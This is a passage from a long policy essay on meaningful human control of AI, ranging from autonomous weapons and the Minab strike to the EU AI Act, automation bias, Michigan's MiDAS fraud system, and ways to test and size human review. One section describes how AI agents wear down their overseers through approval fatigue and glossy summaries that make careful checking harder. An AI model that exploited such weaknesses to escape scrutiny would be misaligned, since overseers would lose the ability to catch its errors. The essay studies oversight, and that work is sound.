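Shany and Shereshevsky illustrate the choice with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He did not fire, partly because a man in that state looked like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". Their argument would also cover a soldier who held fire on a whim rather than out of compassion, because they think it matters that the outcome is still open. They also fear that autonomous weapons would make wars more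 destructive by always using all the force the law allows, whereas people use it selectively.

A commander can restore some of this restraint in advance, for instance by setting a drone to ignore soldiers who are running away. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such weapons would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. They add that programmed restraint would still follow a script, a distinction that may matter in philosophical debates about free will but would matter much less to a soldier who was spared.

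They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. If soldiers would unlawfully kill 50 civilians in a campaign and the weapons 45, their argument might still favor the soldiers. If the weapons would kill only five, keeping the soldiers for the sake of an occasional act of mercy would be hard to defend. Under this argument, an army would have to make a strong case that a weapon's better compliance with the law makes up for the loss of human choice, but the argument does not support an unconditional ban. They suggest that armies make this case in the legal review of new weapons.

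They see software that only recommends targets as different because an officer can still refuse. They consider this formal ability enough even if the officer usually defers to the software, since soldiers under heavy pressure also remain responsible for what they do. They treat the software's accuracy as a separate question, and it is usually the more urgent one for civilians, because an officer can only choose to spare people the officer knows about.

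The tests can give different answers for the same weapon:

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing | Freedom to hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles in open sea | Likely, because few other objects there behave like missiles | Yes, if the captain understands its limits | Hardly matters, because the target is a missile |
| A drone hunts tanks for an hour along a front line | Partial, because it may not recognize a crew that is surrendering | Yes, if the commander knows that | Only before launch, or by recalling it |
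| A drone hunts individual fighters in a town | Doubtful, because who counts as a fighter depends on context | Doubtful, because its mistakes are hard to foresee | Only before launch, or by recalling it |
| An officer approves strikes that software recommends | Only if the data are current and the officer can check them | Only if someone understands how the software can fail | Yes, at least formally |

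The drone in the town is the hardest to justify, because it does badly on all three tests. The ship's gun is the easiest, although a rule that required human approval for every shot would forbid it.

### The rules as of December 2026

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each strike. The general law of war applies to them, but Shany and Shereshevsky find it difficult to argue that this law already prohibits them. They see more support in human rights law for requiring human control. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. The committee did not settle whether such weapons could meet that condition.

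The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. Human Rights Watch (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require anyone to approve individual targets, so a commander's judgment in launching a weapon may be enough to meet its standard.

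The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. In December 2024, it adopted one calling for further consultations, with 166 states in favor, three against and 15 abstaining. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution. The votes show broad concern, but the resolutions are not legally binding.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. At its November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus,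 so any one of them can block a proposal.

On November 21 they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2:00 a.m. the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after objections from Russia, both "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Reuters also reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. The agreement, which the conference's chair, Julien Thoeni, called a significant achievement, lets the talks continue but does not restrict any weapon.

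AI companies have set some limits of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was not reliable enough for them, a reason that would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced soon afterwards, barred the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That limit depends on how much control the law and the department require, and Directive 3000.09 leaves this largely to judgement.

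### The strike on the school in Minab

A rule about weapons that select their own targets would not cover an attack that an officer approves on a computer's recommendation. The deadliest recent example may be such an attack. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

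The causes are less certain. Erfan's newsletter, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline oversimplifies this account by mentioning only the AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026.

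There is less evidence that a person made the final decision than many accounts suggest. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made it, but this was an informed opinion, not a finding. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by November 26, according to Newsweek.

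If Petraeus is right, the strike had a human in the loop and would satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky's standard, because someone could have refused to fire. It would still fail the tracking test if the targeting data did not show that the building was a school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave almost this example in 2018, writing that a system under control would register the presence of children at the target. Whether the strike passes the tracing test depends on who knew the images were out of date and who was responsible for replacing them.

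The case cannot show whether an autonomous weapon would have done better or worse. A weapon relying on the same outdated images might have hit the same building, though it might have called off the attack if it could recognize a playground. The case also cannot show how much the AI contributed, because analysts working by hand could have relied on outdated intelligence too, although they might have had more time to notice the mistake. A single disaster cannot show how often human approval prevents one. Even to judge the approval in this case, investigators would have to establish what the officer saw, how long the officer had to check it, and whether the officer could realistically have refused.

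## How to check that human control is real

The questions facing investigators of the Minab strike also apply whenever an organization says a person controls its civilian AI system. European law will soon require providers of high-risk systems to make human control possible, but research on how people supervise machines suggests this will often not be enough.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its setting. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For an official who oversees the benefits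 agency's suspension software, they might mean the following:

1. **Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults.** The official knows that the software cannot read hospital letters.
2. **Remain aware of automation bias,** the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** The official knows whether a score of 0.8 means probable fraud or just an unusual record.
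4. **Disregard, override or reverse an output,** or decide not to use the system at all.
5. **Intervene, or stop the system safely.** Here a safe stop would keep payments going instead of freezing them.

The second item is the weakest, because people who know about a bias can still have it. A warning on the login screen might keep the official aware of automation bias without changing any decisions.

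Article 14 allows full automation in the everyday sense. The software may suspend payments by default if someone can monitor it and step in, so an overseer on the loop can be enough. A system that nobody could monitor or stop would not comply. Under data protection law, the test is instead whether a person meaningfully contributed to a particular decision.

Article 14 does require human approval in one case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

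None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

- **December 2, 2027:** Article 14 starts to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, among them benefits, recruitment and policing.
- **August 2, 2028:** It starts to apply to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
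- **August 2, 2030:** Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by this date even if the system is older than the rules.

Other systems in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely, while a benefits agency would have to make its old software comply by 2030.

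Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no official standard that defines effective oversight.

### How often overseers miss errors

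Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. Green criticizes the policies for resting on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because an agency can justify buying a flawed system by pointing to the employee who checks it. Green reviewed policies and earlier research but did not test the 41 arrangements in practice, so some may work better than the general evidence suggests.

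Experiments show that a machine's suggestions can strongly influence experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

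A more accurate AI can also make the people overseeing it perform worse. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* discusses Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Dell'Acqua randomly gave some recruiters a more accurate AI than others. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. An organization that improves its AI therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep checking as carefully.

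### How AI agents wear down their overseers

Reviewing one X-ray is simpler than supervising an AI agent, which may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually damages the abilities it depends on. (Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 paper calling for a ban on fully autonomous agents.)

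The user's attention suffers first, because they have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After approving many harmless requests, people stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

Operators' skills fade gradually when they rely on automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator still has to take over in the hardest cases. She called this an "irony of automation." Communications of the ACM reports on a study of doctors who routinely used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they had a detection rate of 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before AI was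 introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists for a year and also found that early gains from AI hid a loss of expertise.

Mitchell and colleagues add a third, more speculative problem. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even harder.

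Their position paper has no experiment of its own. They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve less but interrupt more could be an early sign of it. The paper's argument is strongest where an overseer seldom does the underlying work, as with an official who has not assessed a claim unaided for years.

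### Where the failure starts

Human oversight can fail for reasons other than an inattentive overseer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into five types and applies this classification to a March 2018 crash, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel.

| Where the failure starts | The Uber crash | A benefits agency |
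|---|---|---|
| The machine | The software could not classify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk | The software reads a hospital letter as a blank page |
| The process | The car warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact | Officials have ten seconds per case |
| The interface | The setup let the operator watch a video while on duty | The letter is three menus away from the "approve" button |
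| The person | The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone | A tired official accepts every suspension |
| Outside pressures | The law held the operator responsible, but not the company | A minister demands savings by the end of the year |

The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing anything from the operator. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next four seconds, and predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her. Training operators more would have addressed only one row of the table.

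Chiodo and colleagues also classify arrangements by how much the person can contribute. Under *trivial monitoring*, the person can stop the machine but not otherwise affect its reasoning. Uber's operator had this role. With an *endpoint action*, the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking a penalty from a list. In an *involved interaction*, the machine and the person take turns. The software might prompt an official to enter whether the claimant called, then whether she has a medical certificate, and use each answer in its next step. Answering 20 yes-or-no questions this way is also much easier for a person than choosing from the million or so possible combinations of answers.

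One argument for involved interaction between an official and the software is that the questions reveal something about how the software is reaching its result. But after 20 exchanges, it may be impossible to work out which of them caused a mistake. Frequent questions can also tire people, so more interaction does not guarantee better oversight.

### How a powerless reviewer takes the blame

Suppose the agency's official has ten seconds per case and cannot see hospital letters. The software proposes suspending payments to the woman in hospital, the official clicks "approve", and she loses her rent money. The log contains the official's name, the time and the word "approved". An inquiry that relies on the log will find human error. The agency disciplines or retrains the official and keeps the software, so the next claimant in hospital loses her payment too.

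This is the "moral crumple zone" (the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term) that Karen Yeung warned about. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The arrangement is unfair to the official, who could not have known about the letter. It also protects the faulty system, because the organization appears to have found and fixed the cause.

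Reviewers can still deserve some blame. The warning in the Uber car came too late to help, but an operator who had been watching the road might have seen the pedestrian earlier. Blaming a reviewer is fair only if a careful person with the same information, time and authority could have prevented the harm. Otherwise, responsibility lies with whoever designed the job. Even a careless reviewer may share the blame with an employer who made carelessness likely.

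### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare chance to compare decisions made with and without staff. According to Government Technology, the agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, and decided cases dating back to 2007.

According to the Associated Press (2017), a lawsuit alleged that the software sent questions to online accounts, where people never saw them, and then ruled against those people when they did not answer. Another Associated Press (2017) report mentions penalties of 400%, which means someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe a further $8,000. The state seized paychecks and tax refunds to collect the money, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). Michigan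 Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

Putting this right took more than eight years:

- **August 2015:** The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases and gave them all to trained staff.
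- **January 2017:** A federal judge halted collection from those accused until staff had individually reviewed their cases and confirmed the findings. A new state law also required human verification of fraud findings.
- **August 2017:** The agency finished its own review and was refunding more than $20.8 million.
- **July 2022:** Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the people suing could seek damages.
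- **January 2024:** A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). It covered about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, notes.

#### What the error rates mean

News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from an early, partial review, which reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

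| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Huq cites these rates, and the agency's announcement confirms them. They are weaker evidence about human review than they seem, for several reasons.

When the agency reversed a case, it withdrew its finding of fraud, but the person could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Accusing them of fraud was still a serious error, because the penalty was based on that accusation.

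The agency also did not send cases to investigators at random, so the cases they received may have been stronger or weaker than the rest from the start. The review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

More importantly, the table includes only cases that ended in a penalty. It leaves out cases where an investigator looked at a flagged claim and cleared the person. The 44% therefore measures how unreliable the findings were after an investigator was involved, but not how many false accusations investigators prevented.

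The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, by May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter, almost the same mistake as Robodebt's. All other causes together led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Staff involvement did not prevent the averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

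Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A conversation at the start might have prevented those false findings, as it did for many Australian job seekers. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that claimants had already been contacted when these cases were first handled, so contact alone was not enough.

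The comparison is consistent with investigators having helped, but it doesn't show how much. Even with human involvement, findings could still be wrong nearly half the time. Michigan's law requiring human verification would not have been enough if the people doing the verifying had kept averaging wages.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers correct some wrong decisions, but they also overturn some right ones. Whether they help depends on three numbers:

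- *e* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of the wrong decisions that reviewers catch.
- *f* is the share of the right decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the errors it removes, *e* × *c*, exceed the errors it adds, (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose the benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. That is 500 wrong decisions and 9,500 right ones. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the right ones, they add 190 errors. They therefore have to catch more than 190 of the 500 wrong decisions, or 38%, before review does any good. The requirement rises steeply as the software improves:

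| Decisions that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors that reviewers add (*f* = 2%) | Share of errors they must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 160 | More than 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | More than 38% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | More than 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | Impossible |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every mistake would leave the agency with 198 errors instead of 100. But if 85% of a system's findings are wrong, as in Michigan, reviewers with the same *f* would need to catch only about one error in 280 to break even.

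Vaccaro and others surveyed more than 100 studies and found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, according to a summary by Wilson and colleagues. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the person, and to improve it otherwise.

The calculation counts all errors equally, but wrongly stopping someone's income is usually worse than wrongly paying her for another month. If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad, reviewers of the 1% system would do some good once they caught 20 of its 100 wrongful suspensions.

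The agency can also choose which cases people review. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and these include 80 of the 100 errors. Reviewers who see only those cases would wrongly overturn about 18 of the 920 right decisions, so they would reduce the total number of errors if they caught at least 19 of the 80 wrong ones. Reviewers may also make fewer mistakes of their own, lowering *f*, if they ask for more evidence before overturning a decision.

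Still, reasons other than accuracy must justify having people review every decision of a very accurate system. These might include what a judge owes a defendant, the need for someone to answer for a grave decision, or people's power to change the rule. Such reasons can justify accepting some extra errors, but anyone who relies on them should acknowledge those errors and estimate how many there will be. The system as a whole also needs continued monitoring, even if its average error rate is low, because a faulty update could raise that rate overnight.

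### Five checks

An organization can test its human review with records it probably already has and a few it can easily create. No single measurement is enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that no one behavior consistently indicated good or bad oversight, and that people could stay busy with an agent without thinking about what it produced.

| Check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
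|---|---|---|
| How often do reviewers change the result? | Almost never, or less often as the day goes on | The system is very accurate |
| Do they catch errors planted on purpose? | They miss many, or catch only obvious ones | The planted errors are unrealistic |
| How long do they spend on a case? | Too little time to read the file, or no more time on hard cases | Reviewers have become quicker with practice |
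| Can they disagree? | They need a manager's permission, or the software ignores their answer | Another person has the power and uses it |
| What happens to those who disagree? | They miss targets, lose bonuses or have to justify themselves at length | Their decisions really were poor |

**Override rates** are the easiest measure to collect and to misread. In the 5% example, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the right decisions changes 490 results out of 10,000, an override rate of 4.9%. A reviewer who changed 490 results at random would have the same rate, but would catch only about 25 of the 500 errors and add about 465 new ones. An organization should never set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by changing results at random, without reading the cases.

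**Planted errors** are more useful because the organization knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. The agency could slip 50 invented files with known mistakes into the queue. If reviewers caught 30, the best estimate of *c* would be 60%, though the true figure could plausibly be about 46% to 74%. Even the low end is above the 38% needed in the example. To estimate *f*, the agency should also plant correct decisions and count how many the reviewers overturn. The files must not affect real claimants and must look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to spot the test.

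**Time per case** can rule out serious review but can't prove it. The bank employee who reviews 200 loan applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each, even if they take no breaks. That may be enough to check a payslip, but not to call an applicant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for times that don't rise as the work gets more complex.

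**Authority to disagree** has to exist in practice as well as in the job description. The simplest test is to pick ten recent overrides and check the final result of each. If an official rejected a suspension, for example, the claimant's payment should have arrived as usual. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a machine might ignore a person's answers or even reverse them, and an assessor can detect that only by comparing the answers with the final results. The official also needs options that fit the law. The Australian officials who could judge only a job seeker's excuse did not have such options.

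**How reviewers who disagree are treated** is the hardest thing to measure and may matter most. If approving takes one click and overturning takes a page of explanation, a reviewer with a daily quota will approve. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the systems penalize the person whom the AI Act expects to override them. This is an opinion piece, not a study, but an assessor can check the claim in a given workplace. They can see whether reviewers who often disagree with the software get lower performance ratings than their colleagues, and ask reviewers privately about the last time they overruled it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

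Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to rate staff instead of improving the review. If reviewers lose pay for missing planted errors, they may protect themselves by overturning anything doubtful, which raises *f*. It is safer to report results for a whole team and to treat a poor result first as a sign of a problem with the job's design.

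An agency that has already bought a system benefits from finding that its reviewers do well, so outsiders should see the results. Green would start the checking earlier. According to the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, Green wants institutions to justify and evaluate an AI system and put it through democratic review and approval, instead of relying on individual overseers. For the suspension software, the agency would have to publish its estimates of *e*, *c* and *f* from a trial before it stopped anyone's payment.

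## How to choose the level of human control for a system

An organization must decide what people should control before it can check whether its human review works, and often before the system has run at all. The right choice depends on how a wrong decision would affect someone, whether anyone could undo it, and what a human reviewer would add.

### The procedure

1. **List the system's decisions and their effects.** Include effects on people who do not use the system, and take each decision through the remaining steps separately.
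2. **Name the right that each decision touches, and how badly.** Losing a week's income is worse for someone without savings, and a fault that hits 10,000 people is worse than one that hits ten.
3. **Ask whether anyone can undo the effect, and how much time there is to intervene.** An agency can repay money but may not be able to reverse an eviction. If the payment stops on Friday and the rent is due on Monday, a monthly audit comes too late.
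4. **Ask whether a person would judge better.** Give reviewers and the software the same past cases, with known answers, and compare the results. People may do better only on some kinds of case, such as those with a letter to read, and could then review just those.
5. **Choose the control,** using the table below.
6. **Add a remedy for the affected person.** Decide who can reverse the decision, how quickly, and who pays for the damage in the meantime.
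7. **Set a date and a list of events that reopen the choice.** A software update, a new use, a change in the law or a serious mistake should each count.

| A wrong decision would be | Main control |
|---|---|
| Serious and hard to undo, with time for a person to judge it | Approval |
| Serious, but easy for a person to notice and halt in time | Power to stop |
| Minor, or easy to put right completely | Later review |
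| Too fast for anyone to halt | Limits set in advance, plus later review |

A decision can fit two rows, for instance if it is both irreversible and too fast to halt. If limits don't reduce the risk of such a decision enough, the organization should not let the system make it.

A system may need more human control than the table indicates. The law may set a minimum level of control, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, and a few decisions, such as a prison sentence, may need to be made by a person even if the software is more accurate.

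### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to judge whether the state may limit a right. A limit has to pass four steps:

- **Legitimate aim:** the state is pursuing a goal important enough to justify limiting a right.
- **Suitability:** the limit actually helps to achieve that goal.
- **Necessity:** no less harmful measure would achieve it about as well.
- **Fair balance:** the benefit is worth the harm to the people affected.

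The test does not apply to absolute rights. Private companies often don't have to pass it in court, but they can still use it to check their own reasoning.

An agency that wants to stop having officials approve suspensions has to justify the change by the benefits of dropping the approval, usually lower staff costs and faster decisions. The money the software saves by sorting records doesn't count, because the software could still sort records if officials approved the results.

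Proposals to remove all human control will often fail at the necessity step, because there are many intermediate arrangements. The agency could have officials approve only the doubtful cases, or give claimants notice and review the cases of those who object. If either would save nearly as much money, removing all human control is unnecessary.

The test leaves a lot to judgement. "About as well" has no fixed meaning, and nobody has a common unit for comparing public savings with a missed rent payment, so two careful judges could disagree about the balance. The test is still useful because the agency has to name the alternatives it rejected and give reasons that others can dispute.

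### What human control costs

A fair balance has to include the people who would be worse off with a human in charge.

The most obvious drawback of human review is delay. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, acknowledge that it can be too slow in a medical emergency. Human review can also do harm in routine care, when patients wait weeks for a doctor or go without one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the state's trials of AI in regulated professions, says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioral health care. Cost and a shortage of providers can also keep patients from renewing prescriptions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

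Reviewers are also expensive, and the money spent on checking correct decisions is not available for anything else.

They are inconsistent too. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, has had its own physicians check the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months they agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. For the others they asked for more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. In most of these cases the second physician disagreed with the request, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. How soon a patient got her medicine could therefore depend on which physician opened her file. (The sample was small.)

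Finally, reviewers who overrule software that is more accurate than they are harm some people. These people are easy to overlook because a patient, for example, rarely knows what treatment the software would have chosen.

### Schemes that match oversight to risk

Several published schemes cover parts of the procedure. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four elements:

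1. Analyze the system's context and risks, including whether AI is an appropriate solution at all.
2. Consult the people it may affect.
3. Assess the risks and impacts.
4. Plan how to reduce them, provide remedies and review the results over time.

Assessors rate each harm by its probability and severity. Severity combines *scale* (how serious the harm is), *scope* (how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and for how long) and *reversibility*. These are good measures for the second and third steps of the procedure above. But the method is not legally binding, organizations may use only parts of it, and it is deliberately flexible about how they meet its aims. Assessors also have to compare unlike risks, such as a small chance of ruining a few people and a near-certainty of annoying thousands. Even if they rate severity and probability accurately, they cannot tell from those ratings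 whether a reviewer would reduce the risk.

Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend a human in the loop for high- or medium-risk uses, a human on the loop for low-risk ones, and a human in command where ultimate authority matters, as in public policy or defense. These rules are quick to apply, but the result depends heavily on how the assessor describes the use. For example, they list financial fraud detection under on-the-loop control. That may suit a bank that holds a card payment for ten minutes, but it would be a poor choice for a finding of fraud like Michigan's, with its severe penalties. Their terms also need care, because in their example of human-in-command, a researcher approves, changes or rejects each of the AI's predictions, which is closer to what most people call human-in-the-loop.

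In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) give more weight to time in choosing the level of control for infrastructure such as power grids. They would let software balance a grid's load without human participation because people cannot react within milliseconds. Engineers would first have to build in safety limits and a fallback. They want human approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after a failure, and human command in a crisis. An operator may need to switch between these arrangements or use several at once.

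Sharma and Pursiainen list criteria including risk, response time, the operator's mental load and the respective strengths of people and AI, but do not rank them, so an operator still has to decide what to do about an action that is both dangerous and urgent. They also concede that stress and information overload impair people's judgement in a crisis, which is when their scheme relies on it most.

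### A spam filter

Suppose an email service moves suspected spam to a separate folder and deletes it after 30 days. Moving a message usually does little harm, though it could hide a job offer with a deadline. The recipient can find the message during those 30 days, but nobody can recover it afterwards.

A human reviewer might recognize some wanted messages that the filter misses. But the reviewer would have to read other people's mail, which intrudes on their privacy much more than a misplaced message does. Review would also be very expensive, because checking a million messages a day at five seconds each would take about 174 people working eight-hour shifts.

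The service should therefore let the filter work without approval and leave later review to the recipient. The filter should never move messages from the recipient's contacts or delete anything early. A button should let the recipient restore a misfiled message and correct the filter. If the service rejects a message outright, it should notify the sender.

The level of human control should be reconsidered if the service shortens the 30 days, or if an employer starts using the same filter to discard job applications. The employer's code might be identical, but a mistake could deprive someone of a job.

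### Suspending a benefit

After a claimant misses an appointment, the benefits agency's software can decide to send a warning, suspend the next payment or restore a payment. Suspending a payment affects the claimant's right to a fair procedure and may leave her without money for food or rent. The agency can repay her later, but if she has been evicted by then, the money may not get her home back.

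The agency could give five days' notice and let the software suspend anyone who does not object. This would protect most people who can answer, but silence is weak evidence that someone has no excuse. It would fail the woman in hospital, who may not see the notice, and probably others who are ill, homeless or confused.

An official should therefore approve each suspension, after giving notice and making a real attempt to reach the claimant. The official needs access to medical letters and the power to be lenient. The software can restore payments by itself, because a mistake in the claimant's favor does much less harm. It can also send warnings without approval if staff audit a sample and the warnings do not count toward a later penalty.

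Removing the official would fail the proportionality test, at least with plausible figures. Suppose the software proposes 2,000 suspensions a month and an official spends 20 minutes reviewing each, at $45 an hour. The review costs $30,000 a month. If a quarter of the proposals are wrong and officials catch half of those, they prevent 250 wrongful suspensions, at a cost of $120 for each one prevented. Dropping the review would save public money, which is a legitimate aim. But $120 is a small amount to spend to keep someone from losing her income by mistake, so the balance is clearly against removing the official.

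A lower error rate could change the answer. If only 1% of the proposals were wrong, officials who caught half of the errors would prevent ten wrongful suspensions a month, at a cost of $3,000 each. The agency might then require an official's approval only when the claimant objects, cannot be reached or has a known illness, and spend the savings on faster appeals.

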